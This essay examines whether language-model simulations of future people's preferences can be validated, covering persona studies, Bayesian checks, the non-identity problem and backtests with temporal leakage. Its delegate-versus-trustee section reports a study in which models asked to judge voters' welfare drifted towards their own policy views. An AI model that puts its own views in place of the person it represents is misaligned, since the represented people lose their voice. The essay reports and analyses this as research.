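# Validating simulated preferences of people who do not yet exist

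## Simulating future people, and why the answers cannot be checked directly

A simulated future person is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, prompted or trained to answer as a person living at a specified future time. Researchers and public bodies have begun to build these simulations because many decisions made today will mostly affect people who are not yet alive to object.

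Suppose a coastal town council must choose between raising its sea wall and moving two streets inland. A member of staff asks a chatbot to answer as a 30-year-old nurse living in the town in 2060 and say which option she would have wanted. The chatbot gives a fluent answer that mentions a flood in 2051 and favours moving the streets. The councillors cannot find out, even by asking follow-up questions, whether the nurses of 2060 would agree. A simulation's fidelity is how closely its answers match those the simulated people would give, and nobody can measure it directly for people not yet born.

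### How a persona is made

A prompt creates the nurse by describing a person, and the model answers in the manner of someone who fits the description. The model fills in whatever the description leaves out from patterns in its training text. All of that text dates from before 2060, and much of any text about 2060 is presumably forecast or fiction. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the answers, and that a bare demographic label can push a model towards a stereotype.

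A council with more time would add documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. A search program picks relevant passages from a chosen collection, such as sea-level projections or the regional population forecast, and pastes them into the prompt before the model answers. This gives the persona evidence about conditions in 2060, but nothing about what people in those conditions will want, except where the passages include guesses about it.

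Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records of how particular groups had answered them. This reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the models also did well on surveys and groups outside the training set. However, all of these groups were made up of living people who could be surveyed.

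In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) argue for including such personas in collective decisions. Future generations, animals and the natural environment bear the consequences of these decisions but cannot object to them. Scheuermann and Aristidou use the term "AI Voice" for the output of an AI system that acts as a proxy for these absent parties. The proxy's power depends on whether it may speak and whether it may decide. A facilitator may do neither, but might reserve time on the agenda for future residents' concerns. A consultant speaks but has no vote. An optimizer decides without joining the discussion, for instance by dividing up a conservation budget. A collaborator both argues and votes.

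The article discusses the risks, chiefly bias, and proposes three safeguards: involving stakeholders and domain experts, disclosing the training data, and teaching users how the systems work. These are sensible for a system that simulates a firm's customers, but the first is only partly possible for future residents, because they can't be asked whether the system represents their views correctly. The article also borrows a distinction from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, between output that stays within the range of a model's training data and output that extrapolates beyond it. Its example of extrapolation is AlphaGo, which developed new strategies for the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. AlphaGo's strategies could be tested immediately because every game had a winner, but there is no such test for the nurse's opinion about the sea wall.

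Maruyama's 2026 project, *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI*, builds on future design, a method in which living participants deliberate as an imaginary future generation. This role-play is hard to run on a large scale, so Maruyama asks whether generative AI, supplied with retrieved scientific evidence, can act as the future generation and talk with participants. Maruyama then uses argument mining, software that picks out claims and reasons in what people say or write, to measure how the participants' environmental ethics shift. This measures a change in people alive today, and a persona that got 2060 entirely wrong might change their ethics just as much.

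EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a workshop, run by the European Commission's in-house researchers, where participants used small speaking devices to talk with four AI personas of young EU citizens from 2040. According to EU Policy Lab's *Coming of Age 20/40*, the designers drew on trend research and speculative fiction, and wanted visitors to leave with sharper questions rather than answers. Participants said it is hard to design policy for people whose values are largely unknown, and found some of the personas' answers too specific. Both complaints seem right. A language model will state an opinion about identity checks in 2040 as readily and as firmly as it states the boiling point of water.

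### How researchers check simulations of living people

If the nurse lived in 2026, the council could go and ask some nurses. That is in essence how researchers validate a simulation of living people: they collect real answers, known as ground truth, and count how often the simulation matches them. The count means little until it has something on either side of it. Below it goes a baseline, a simple rule that a simulation must beat to show any skill. Above it goes a ceiling, usually how often people give the same answer when someone asks them again. (The ceiling is a rough one. A simulation that captured a person's settled view could in principle do better than that person's own wavering second answer.)

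Park, Zou and colleagues did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). Each person gave a two-hour interview to an AI interviewer, filled in surveys and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers then built simulations of each person from different amounts of information. They scored the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, withholding the person's answer to whichever question was being predicted.

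| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A persona built from demographics closes only about a twentieth of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, whereas the interview and survey together close about two-thirds. Park and colleagues also found that the demographic persona agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. Its answers also varied too little, with a spread about 70% as wide as that of real answers. Richer information corrected roughly half of such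 distortions, but it did not help in games played with real money, where no prompted simulation clearly beat predicting the average choice for everyone.

The council's nurse has an age, a job and an address, which puts her in the demographics row. The council cannot interview her because she does not exist yet.

### Two results that point different ways

Two studies from 2026 show how far the verdict can depend on what researchers ask a model to reproduce.

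In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked both Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to read two completed life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied income, age at death, hardship at work and other details in 28 story templates, producing 21,270 distinct pairs. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population. The team collected the model's choices before publishing any of the human data, so GPT-5.4 cannot have been trained on the results.

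Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with people's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and at 0.36, or about 68% agreement, when it reasoned first. The model's choice is therefore a better predictor of what a random American will choose than another American's choice is.

Part of the explanation is that people's choices are noisy. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time, while the model was much more consistent. The study therefore used a statistical model to separate noise from real differences in taste. It estimated that in an average pair about 80% of people truly prefer the same story, and that GPT-5.4 picks the majority's side 86% of the time, or 92% with reasoning. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, but even a model that always picked the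 majority's favourite would have reached a correlation of only about 0.39, so GPT-5.4 was close to the best result possible when giving everyone the same answer.

The choices can also be used to work out how much income people would give up for a longer life or an easier job. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, its valuations of both were within 50% of the human ones. With reasoning, they were off by 50% to 150%. Telling the model about a respondent's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results.

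In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) set language models a task closer to the council's. In 2017 a citizens' panel in South Korea considered whether the country should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberation. For each of six language models, the researchers built 498 agents, each with the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of one real respondent. The agents answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

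Among real panel members who took a side, 57% initially favoured resuming construction, compared with 29% to 89% across the models. Support in the real panel then barely changed, from 59.3% after the study materials to 59.2% after the deliberation, while the simulated panels shifted by up to 18 points during their debates. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the real panel recommended. Every model correctly named the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly and without a persona, so a lack of information about the outcome does not explain the difference. Exchanging arguments also made little difference, since agents that never saw one another's contributions finished within 9 points of those that did.

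The same researchers had earlier compared 640 invented Korean personas with national surveys on environmental and family policy. With the main model, the personas' answers differed from the survey results by an average of 29 points. The answers correctly showed which of two demographic groups favoured a policy more in 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than chance.

Some of the models' error may come from the setup, since three rounds of text are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators, and five facts are too few to describe a person well. On the reactors, the models usually identified which of two groups was more in favour when the real groups differed widely. But the simulated opinions were badly off before any debate began, so the short debate can't explain all of the error.

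The two results can be partly reconciled because the tasks test different things. In the life-story task, a model scores well by naming what most people prefer, on matters such as health and money where most people lean the same way. In the reactor task, it has to predict how opinion splits and how it changes over time. Together with Park and colleagues' table, the studies suggest that current models are decent at estimating what the typical respondent thinks but poor at estimating how groups differ or how views on policy change. Three studies with different questions and models can't establish this. The pattern is still awkward for the council, because the reason to consult a nurse of 2060 instead of a nurse of 2026 is that she may want something different.

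### What is missing for the unborn

All these researchers could check simulated answers against real ones. The council has no real answers from 2060, so it cannot score the simulated nurse. It can still write down a baseline, such as the most common answer in the town today, but it cannot learn how often that baseline would be right, so it cannot tell whether the nurse beats it. It cannot measure the ceiling either, because that would require asking people from 2060 the same question twice. Somebody could poll the nurses in 2060, but by then the town will have already built the wall or moved the streets.

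Future people also cannot give the interviews and survey answers that improve simulations of living people. Abdel Haq and colleagues suspect that their model did well because novels, obituaries and online discussions record what people value. They suggest applying the method to populations that cannot be surveyed but left written traces, such as past generations. People born in 2030 have left no such traces, so a model simulating them has to draw on what other people wrote.

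The same obstacle applies to a more forgiving standard. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) point out that a stand-in for an absent person is adequate if the group's decision is, on average, as good by the members' own preferences as it would have been with that person present. The stand-in need not reproduce the person's words. This is arguably the standard a council ought to care about, but testing it requires a person who could have attended, or at least a record of that person's preferences. The team used opinions and critiques that British participants had written themselves.

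*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) holds, as one of its conditions, that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Taken literally, that forbids simulating future people, since the unborn cannot participate in anything. A defender of AI Voice could reply that the unborn are absent from the discussion either way, and that a poor proxy is better than none. The reply has some force, but it depends on the proxy being poor rather than misleading. A misleading proxy could be worse than none, because it would confidently support the wrong policy. The dispute therefore depends on how accurately the simulation represents future people's preferences, and on whether anyone can get evidence about that.

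Because the real answers are unavailable, the council can only use proxy checks, which test the simulation against something else. It could give a model information up to 1990 and see whether it predicts what surveys found in 2020, ideally using a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before the chosen date. It could also compare the simulated nurse's answers with those of living people who try to think as residents of 2060, or put the question to several models and see whether they agree. Passing these checks would show only that the model can predict 2020 survey results, that its answers match those of present-day role-players, or that language models agree with one another. Concluding that the simulation matches the nurses of 2060 would take a further argument and a large inference. Anthis and colleagues list accuracy outside familiar populations and instruments among the unsolved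 challenges in simulation research, and note that most tests so far have used the best-established questionnaires on the best-studied people.

### How much a passed check is worth

Passing a check is evidence that a simulation is accurate only to the extent that an accurate simulation is more likely to pass than an inaccurate one. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

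Suppose that before any test, the council thinks its simulation has a 20% chance of being accurate, meaning close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. An accurate simulation would pass the check 90% of the time, and an inaccurate one 60% of the time. Of 100 such simulations, 20 would be accurate, and 18 of those would pass. The other 80 would be inaccurate, and 48 of those would pass. Accurate simulations would therefore make up 18 of the 66 passes, or about 27%, so a pass would raise the council's estimate only from 20% to 27%.

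With a different check that only 10% of inaccurate simulations would pass, the same 18 accurate simulations pass but only 8 inaccurate ones do, so about 69% of those that pass (18 out of 26) are accurate. Accurate simulations have a 90% chance of passing either check, so the difference comes entirely from how often inaccurate ones pass.

In general form:

odds of accuracy after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if accurate ÷ pass rate if inaccurate)

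The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 for the lenient check and 9 for the strict one. At a ratio of 1, a pass provides no evidence that a simulation is accurate. The same calculation works for failures, using failure rates instead of pass rates. The lenient check fails 2 of the 20 accurate simulations and 32 of the 80 inaccurate ones, so a simulation that fails has about a 6% chance of being accurate. A lenient check is therefore a reasonable basis for rejecting a simulation but a poor one for accepting it.

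The Korean experiments include a real example of a check with very little power. Jang and colleagues had two other AI models grade the main model's policy debates on standard measures of good discussion. The debates were respectful, and the share of turns that responded to another speaker rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.94 in the third. A councillor might well find the transcripts persuasive. But the same personas missed the national surveys by 29 points, and agents who talked only to themselves scored at least as well on respect and on giving reasons. If inaccurate simulations usually pass such a test, its likelihood ratio cannot be far above 1, because accurate ones can pass at most 100% of the time.

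Here the surveys showed which simulations were inaccurate, so it was possible to see which other checks those simulations passed. No surveys of people living in 2060 exist yet. The whole calculation depends on how often inaccurate simulations pass, and that rate has to come from argument or from another population whose answers have already been collected.

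## What would make a claim about future people's preferences true

The council has to decide what would make a simulation inaccurate before it can know how often inaccurate simulations pass a check. Its request to the chatbot did not specify this. A model asked which option the nurse "would have wanted" might predict what she will tell a survey or assess what would be good for her, and the same answer can be a correct prediction but a wrong assessment, or the reverse.

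### Five readings of one answer

Suppose the simulated nurse says that the town should have moved the two streets. Her answer could be any of these claims.

| What the answer reports | The claim about the town | What could show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes people will hold | In 2060 most of the town's nurses will say that moving the streets was the better option | A survey in 2060 |
| Attitudes under a stated scenario | If the sea has risen 40 cm by 2060, most will say so | A survey in 2060, but only if the sea has risen by about that much |
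| Choices | Offered a wall or a move at the same cost, most would pick the move | A vote, or people's behaviour, when they face that choice |
| Interests | Moving the streets would leave them better off, whatever they think of it | Records of flood damage, health and income, given an agreed standard of "better off" |
| Wants after informed reflection | Most would favour the move if they knew the facts and had thought them over | A deliberation in 2060, given an agreed standard of "informed" |

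Each claim would need its own kind of support, such as a forecasting record for attitudes or an argument about welfare for interests.

The attitude claim is the easiest to refute, provided it names a definite population. Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor note that "future generations" can mean people born in certain years or people of a certain age at a certain time, and that writers seldom say which places they mean or how far ahead they are looking. For the town, someone also has to decide whether to count people who moved away because of the wall, since a model that is right about the residents of 2060 could still be wrong about everyone who would have liked to live there.

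The more detailed a scenario is, the harder it is to refute a claim about what people in it would want. A claim about a persona who lives after a 43 cm sea-level rise, a flood in 2051 and a national ban on coastal building can be tested only if that exact combination occurs, which it almost certainly won't. A very broad scenario avoids this problem but covers many different worlds, and people might want different things in each.

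Choices differ from attitudes because people do not always act as they talk. A simulation that predicts survey answers may still fail to predict choices, as Park and colleagues' money games showed. The town's case is harder still because, once a wall stands, nobody in 2060 will face the choice that the council faces in 2026. The closest evidence would be a later vote on raising the wall again, or the prices people pay for houses behind it, and neither would reflect quite the same choice.

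Claims about future people's interests mix facts with values. In *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (2024), Setälä argues that people who do not exist have no actual interests yet, only potential ones. To act on these, policymakers must predict the consequences of each option, work out what people in those circumstances will need, and decide how much weight to give those needs against the needs of people alive now. Later events can expose mistakes in the predictions, but they can't settle how to weigh the needs, or resolve a disagreement between two councillors over whether losing a familiar street harms a resident who never complains about it.

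The claim about reflection is the hardest to define precisely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version in 2004 called "extrapolated volition". *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) describes it as an AI system following the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to deliberate. Something close to this can be observed, since the South Korean reactor panel studied the evidence and deliberated for three days. But whoever made the claim can always reply that three days were too few. The claim becomes testable only if they specify beforehand what information people should get, how long they should have and who should run the discussion.

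### Whether there is anything to be faithful to

A sceptic might object that the whole table is too generous, because in 2026 nothing exists for the nurse's answers to match. The objection can draw on the theory of psychological testing. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer passes easily, because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Applied to simulated future people, the argument goes like this:

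1. A procedure measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results.
2. The preferences of people who are not yet born do not exist.
3. Variations in those preferences therefore cannot cause variations in a model's answers today.
4. So a simulation does not measure those preferences.
5. So there is nothing for a simulation to be faithful to.

Not everyone accepts the first premise. Borsboom and colleagues present it as a departure from current theory, which they describe as focused on epistemology, meaning and correlation. An older, looser view counts a test as valid for anything its scores correlate with. A simulation could be valid in that sense, but nobody could calculate the correlation before 2060, so the council cannot use this definition.

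The premise that future preferences do not exist depends on a view of time. Griffith's *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time* discusses a parallel argument that future persons cannot have rights because they do not exist. Some philosophers hold that past, present and future are equally real, so that the nurse of 2060 exists at a later time much as Paris exists at a distance. Even if they are right, a preference she forms in the 2050s cannot affect what a chatbot writes in 2026. The sceptic can therefore drop the premise about existence, because the premise about causation is enough to show that the simulation is not a measurement.

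A claim about future people's preferences can be more or less accurate even though those preferences do not exist yet, just as an October forecast can be more or less accurate about a November election. People use a barometer's reading of today's air pressure to forecast tomorrow's storm. The storm does not cause the reading, but the falling pressure is part of the weather that brings the storm. A simulated nurse from 2060 could work in a similar way if something in the training text, such as a long trend in attitudes to risk, also shapes what people want in 2060. Whether it does is an empirical question. People trust barometers because they have compared the readings with many storms.

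A forecast can be good before the event in two senses. It can be close to what will happen. If 62% of the town's nurses later say they favour the move, a forecast of 60% was good, although nobody could know this when the council made its decision. (Philosophers who think the future is open may prefer to say that the forecast became correct, but the distinction makes no practical difference to the council.) A forecast can also be well made, whatever happens. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and a 70% forecast of rain from that forecaster is sound even if the day stays dry. Establishing calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and no language model has a record of forecasts made 34 years ahead.

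This reply works for claims about attitudes, because someone can run the survey when 2060 arrives. It works less well for claims about a scenario that never happens or a deliberation that nobody holds. A defender of those claims has to say that there is a fact about what people *would* have said, just as there is a fact that an undropped glass would have broken if someone had dropped it. We can believe this about the glass because people have dropped so many others. For the nurse, the evidence would have to come from populations that resemble hers and went through something like the scenario.

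Setälä holds that there is no way to validate whether the positions people put forward for future generations are authentically those generations' own. That is true when the decision is made, but a later survey can refute a claim about what attitudes people will hold at a specified date.

### Choices that decide who is born

A forecast of attitudes has to be about some population, and the council's decision will change who is in it. Derek Parfit points out in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that if a couple had conceived a month later, their child would have grown from different cells and been a different child. Anything that alters the timing of conceptions therefore alters who exists. Parfit's example is the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. These effects spread with each generation.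 Parfit thinks that two centuries after a community chooses between two energy policies, there might be nobody alive who would also have been born under the other policy.

The same process applies to the town, though over only 34 years. Building the wall closes a road and brings in a construction crew, while moving the streets scatters several dozen households. Under each option different couples meet, and couples who would have met anyway conceive at different times. Residents over 34 in 2060 were alive before the decision, but the 30-year-old nurse was born about four years after it, so she and many of her contemporaries may exist under only one option.

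Parfit's own concern was moral. In his example, a community chooses a risky energy policy that raises its standard of living somewhat for two centuries but then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Those victims would never have been born under the safe policy, so if their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for any of them. Someone who thinks an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone would conclude that the community did nothing wrong. Parfit rejects this conclusion and is inclined to think the objection to the policy is just as strong as it would be if the same people were going to live under either policy.

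Because of this non-identity problem, a simulated future person's complaint that a past decision made her life worse can sound lifelike and still be false. Parfit compares two medical programmes when there is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child, and treat it. The second would test women who plan to conceive, and advise those with a different condition to wait two months until it passes. Each would prevent 1,000 cases of the same disability a year. If the government cancels the first programme, each person born disabled as a result can truthfully say, "Without your decision I would not have this disability." If it cancels the second, nobody can truthfully say this, because waiting would have produced a different child. A chatbot playing one of these adults could make the complaint in either case. Similarly, a simulated nurse who says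 that the wall made her life worse may represent someone who would never have existed without the wall.

Claims about groups hold up better than claims about particular people. Somebody will probably fit the description "a 30-year-old nurse living in the town in 2060" whatever the council does, and a model can forecast the views of whoever fits. But it has to make two forecasts, one for the wall and one for a move, because different people may fit the description in each case.

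### Choices that shape what people want

Even if the same people lived in the town either way, what they wanted might depend on what the council chose. Makoff and Read observe that earlier groups control and create the conditions later ones live in, and they prefer to think of future generations as who we will become, rather than as a separate group at another time. Children who grow up behind the wall may play on it and feel safe there. People who dislike losing the view sell their houses to people who don't mind. If the council moves the streets instead, a salt marsh may grow where the houses stood, and by 2060 the residents may be fond of it.

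Suppose that if the council builds the wall, 70% of residents in 2060 would prefer the wall and 30% the move, and that if it chooses the move, the figures would be reversed. The truth of "Most residents of 2060 will prefer the wall" then depends on which policy the council chooses, because each policy would produce a majority that approves of it.

A model that receives no information about the decision has to blend the two cases. If it treats the wall as 80% likely, its best single estimate of support for the move is:

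0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

No survey would find 38%. A council that took the figure as a verdict for the wall would build it, find only 30% support for the move in 2060, and conclude that the simulation had been roughly right. Had it moved the streets, it would have found 70% support for that and been equally pleased with itself. In general form:

unconditional forecast for option x = sum over decisions d of (probability of d × share preferring x after d)

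An unconditional forecast of the share depends on how likely the council is to make each decision, but the council is supposed to use the forecast to choose between them. The council needs a separate forecast of the share after each decision.

Separate forecasts of residents' preferences after each decision would sometimes help a great deal. If residents would prefer the move after either decision, their preference doesn't depend on the council's choice and counts in favour of moving. If they would prefer whichever option the council rejected, the council should expect complaints and base its decision on other reasons. If they would prefer whichever option the council chose, counting future supporters can't decide the matter.

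Trying to maximise future approval would do harm in some cases. A council that let its poorest streets flood until everyone there had left might find in 2060 that the remaining residents were very satisfied with its flood policy. A perfectly accurate simulation would predict their satisfaction, but it would leave out the people who had gone unless someone had included them in the population.

A claim about future people's preferences can be true or false only if it specifies the decision as well as the circumstances. For example, a claim might be that if a town council builds a sea wall in 2027 and the sea has risen by 30 to 50 cm by 2060, then 25% to 35% of adults living in the town that year will say in a survey that moving the streets would have been better. This is less moving than a simulated nurse's first-person account of a flood, but a survey could prove it wrong.

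Even then, the council needed two forecasts to make its choice, and a survey in 2060 can test only the one for the decision the town takes. Other towns that did move their streets offer some indirect evidence, but their residents may have been keener on moving from the start.

### How much anyone can know about future wants

Philosophers and economists were debating how much we can know about future people's preferences long before anyone used chatbots to simulate them. According to Hubin's summary in *Justice and Future Generations*, the philosopher Martin Golding argued in a 1972 article that people alive now have obligations to later generations only so far as both belong to one moral community. For Golding, membership depended on a shared idea of the good life. Since we can hardly know what remote descendants will regard as a good life, it is doubtful what we should want for them, and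 even whether we owe them anything. Hubin objects that this account leads to an odd form of relativism. Under it, people who came to value different things would lose their claim on us for that reason alone.

In a 1991 lecture, *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*, the economist Robert Solow drew a different conclusion from our ignorance of future people's tastes and technology. He argued that we owe future people a general capacity to be as well off as we are, and for the most part no particular resource or object. On this view, the council should worry less about guessing the nurse's opinion and more about leaving the town solvent and adaptable. That is good advice, but it doesn't settle what to do about the two streets. The town still has to choose between a wall and a move, and either will close off some options.

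Gregory Kavka's 1978 essay *The Futurity Problem* contains the classic reply to arguments from ignorance. Kavka concedes that we don't know in detail what future people will desire. But we do know that they will need food, air, space and fuel for their machines, and that they must meet these needs before they can satisfy most of their other desires. Kavka compares us to a young adult thinking about retirement, who cannot tell whether they will prefer travelling, volunteering or drinking beer. They can still be confident that health, shelter and security for loved ones will matter, and can start saving now.

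The comparison works well for needs but is less reassuring about anything more specific, because a young adult has advantages that the council lacks. The young adult will become the retired person and can meanwhile ask retired people what retirement is like, whereas the council cannot ask anyone what life is like in 2060. Kavka's list also shows how easily a need can be confused with the current means of meeting it. People will surely still need energy, but a town that runs on solar panels and batteries may have little use for fuel.

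*Environmental Ethics*, an essay by the philosopher Ernest Partridge, agrees with Kavka that our descendants will need cropland, water and protection from radiation, whatever their tastes in music or sport. In a later article Partridge denies that we can predict the cultural circumstances of future generations. These claims are consistent, because the first concerns interests and the second concerns the conditions that shape attitudes and choices. Much of the older dispute looks easier to resolve once the two are separated, since Solow can be right that we don't know future people's tastes even if Kavka is right that we know their needs.

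This reconciliation is awkward for simulation, because the council doesn't need a language model to know that the nurse will want a dry house. The wall and the move would both keep her dry. The council hoped to learn which she would prefer, and it can't learn that from Kavka's argument.

### When preferences and interests call for different answers

A model might try to avoid the problem of unknown tastes by reasoning about people's interests instead. Fulay and colleagues tested what happens when models make that switch. They drew on a distinction in political theory between a delegate, who does what constituents would do, and a trustee, who follows independent judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

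The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented American voters. Four models then took both roles for every voter. As delegates, they predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no". In one version the model gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores like this:

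total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. In another version, the model gave only a short-term score and a long-term score, and the researchers varied the weight on each.

The choice of α can decide the vote. Suppose "yes" scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 over the six periods, and "no" scores 70, 65, 60, 55, 50 and 45. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 390 to 345. With α at 0.5, so that each period counts half as much as the one before, "no" wins by about 129 to 97. The predicted consequences are the same in both cases, and nothing anyone observes in 2060 could show which α was correct. A claim about interests can therefore depend on a judgement that no survey will test.

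With most of the weight on the long term, trustees voted very differently from delegates:

| | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Support for increasing immigration | 59% | 92% |
| Support for restricting carbon emissions | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Agreement with the model's own view on contested policies: Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| The same: independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| The same: Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |

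The "model's own view" is the answer a model gave when the researchers asked about the policy without mentioning any voter. On contested policies, where experts disagree, the switch to trustee moved all four models towards their own views on average. Agreement with their own views rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet.

On a charitable reading, the models' views are correct, and a trustee who thinks carefully about a Republican's welfare ought to arrive at them. Alternatively, a model asked what is good for somebody may just give its own views. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the voters are invented and have no real votes or welfare to compare with the answers.

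Trustees generally moved towards the experts on five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and water fluoridation. This offers little support for the charitable reading, because every model already agreed with the experts on those topics before it was given any information about a voter. A model that ignored the voter and repeated its own view would have scored perfectly, so agreement with experts is close to worthless here as a check on whether trustees understand people's interests.

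The pattern had exceptions. On tariffs, GPT-4o mini's agreement with its own view fell from 64% as delegate to 3% as trustee, and its support for the policy depended on the wording. All four models are also several generations old. Still, on contested policies the larger model from each company showed a bigger gap between the roles than the smaller one, so it would be rash to assume that newer models have closed it.

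A living Republican who saw the trustee's vote could object that it was not hers, and she could argue about whether it was good for her. Nobody can object on the nurse's behalf with more authority than the chatbot has. When the council asks what the nurse "would have wanted", the model can answer as either delegate or trustee, and the council can't tell which from a fluent first-person answer.

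## Keeping later knowledge out of a test on the past

People in the past have already answered surveys, so a researcher can use their answers to find out how often an inaccurate simulation passes. This test is called a backtest.

### How a backtest works

1. Choose a past date and a later one, such as 1990 and 2020. The gap between them is the horizon.
2. Restrict the model to what people could have known in 1990.
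3. Ask it how the people of 2020 will answer a particular survey question.
4. Compare its prediction with what the survey found in 2020.
5. Compare its error with the errors of simple baselines.

Suppose that 36% of adults agreed with some statement in 1980, 40% in 1990 and 62% in 2020. The restricted model predicts 55% for 2020 and misses by 7 points. A baseline that assumes no change since 1990 predicts 40% and misses by 22. A straight line through the 1980 and 1990 results predicts 52% and misses by 10. The model beats both baselines on this question, but the researcher would want to test many more questions before concluding that it has skill.

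Restricting the model is the hard step, because the training text of a current model covers 2020 as thoroughly as 1990. Temporal leakage occurs when knowledge from after the supposed cutoff still reaches the model. In the simplest case, the model has seen the survey results. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with an American election survey from 2022. The model's training data runs to October 2023 and, according to the paper, may include documents summarising the survey.

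Leakage can make a useless forecaster look like a good one. Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether support for something rose or fell. A model with no forecasting ability, whose training data included 40 of the outcomes, reproduces those and guesses the other 60, so it gets about 70 right. A model trained on none of the outcomes gets the same score if it forecasts correctly 70% of the time. On 100 questions about 2060, the first model would get only about 50 right, because its training data couldn't include any of the outcomes.

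### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to restrict a current model is to tell it that its knowledge ends in, say, 1990 and hope that it answers accordingly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such prompted cutoffs on three sets of questions. The first set contained direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who the US president is. The second was about the meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The third had 689 questions that depended on the event to be forgotten but never mentioned it. With a cutoff of 2018, for instance, a model should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

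Averaged over three models, the instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on facts and 70% on word meanings, but only 19.2% on the indirect questions.

The questions in a backtest of attitudes are mostly indirect. What people thought in 2020 depended on the events of the preceding decades, so a model that retains information about those events can lean towards the right answer without recalling any survey. Failing to forget also improves the model's score, because the answer it shouldn't be able to give is the correct one.

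Models that reason before answering did better on the indirect questions, with success rates of 70% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48% to 53% for OpenAI's o3, depending on the prompt. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the prompts instead, by having models restate the cutoff and then recall a few relevant facts with their dates. This raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on the indirect questions from 51% to 66%, and the best result for any of their three models was 71%. Asking GPT-4o only to think step by step cut the rate to 25%, possibly because the extra reasoning brought up later facts.

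These rates depend heavily on the test. The same basic instruction changed GPT-4o's answers to indirect questions 14% of the time in Gao and colleagues' study and 57% in Asai and colleagues', who kept only questions that every model could answer correctly without a cutoff. All of these models are now old, and current ones may well do better. But if an instruction fails on three questions in ten and the researcher doesn't know which three, they can't separate forecasting from memory in the final score.

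### Waiting for new surveys

If a survey took place after a model's training data ended, the model has no knowledge of the results to exclude. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of filling in missing survey answers, includes such tests. Training data for one of its models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ends in June 2024. The surveys include a German election study from February to April 2025 and 254,773 American health interviews from July 2024 onwards. The researchers chose the German questions using only the 2021 edition, so that nothing from 2025 could influence the choice.

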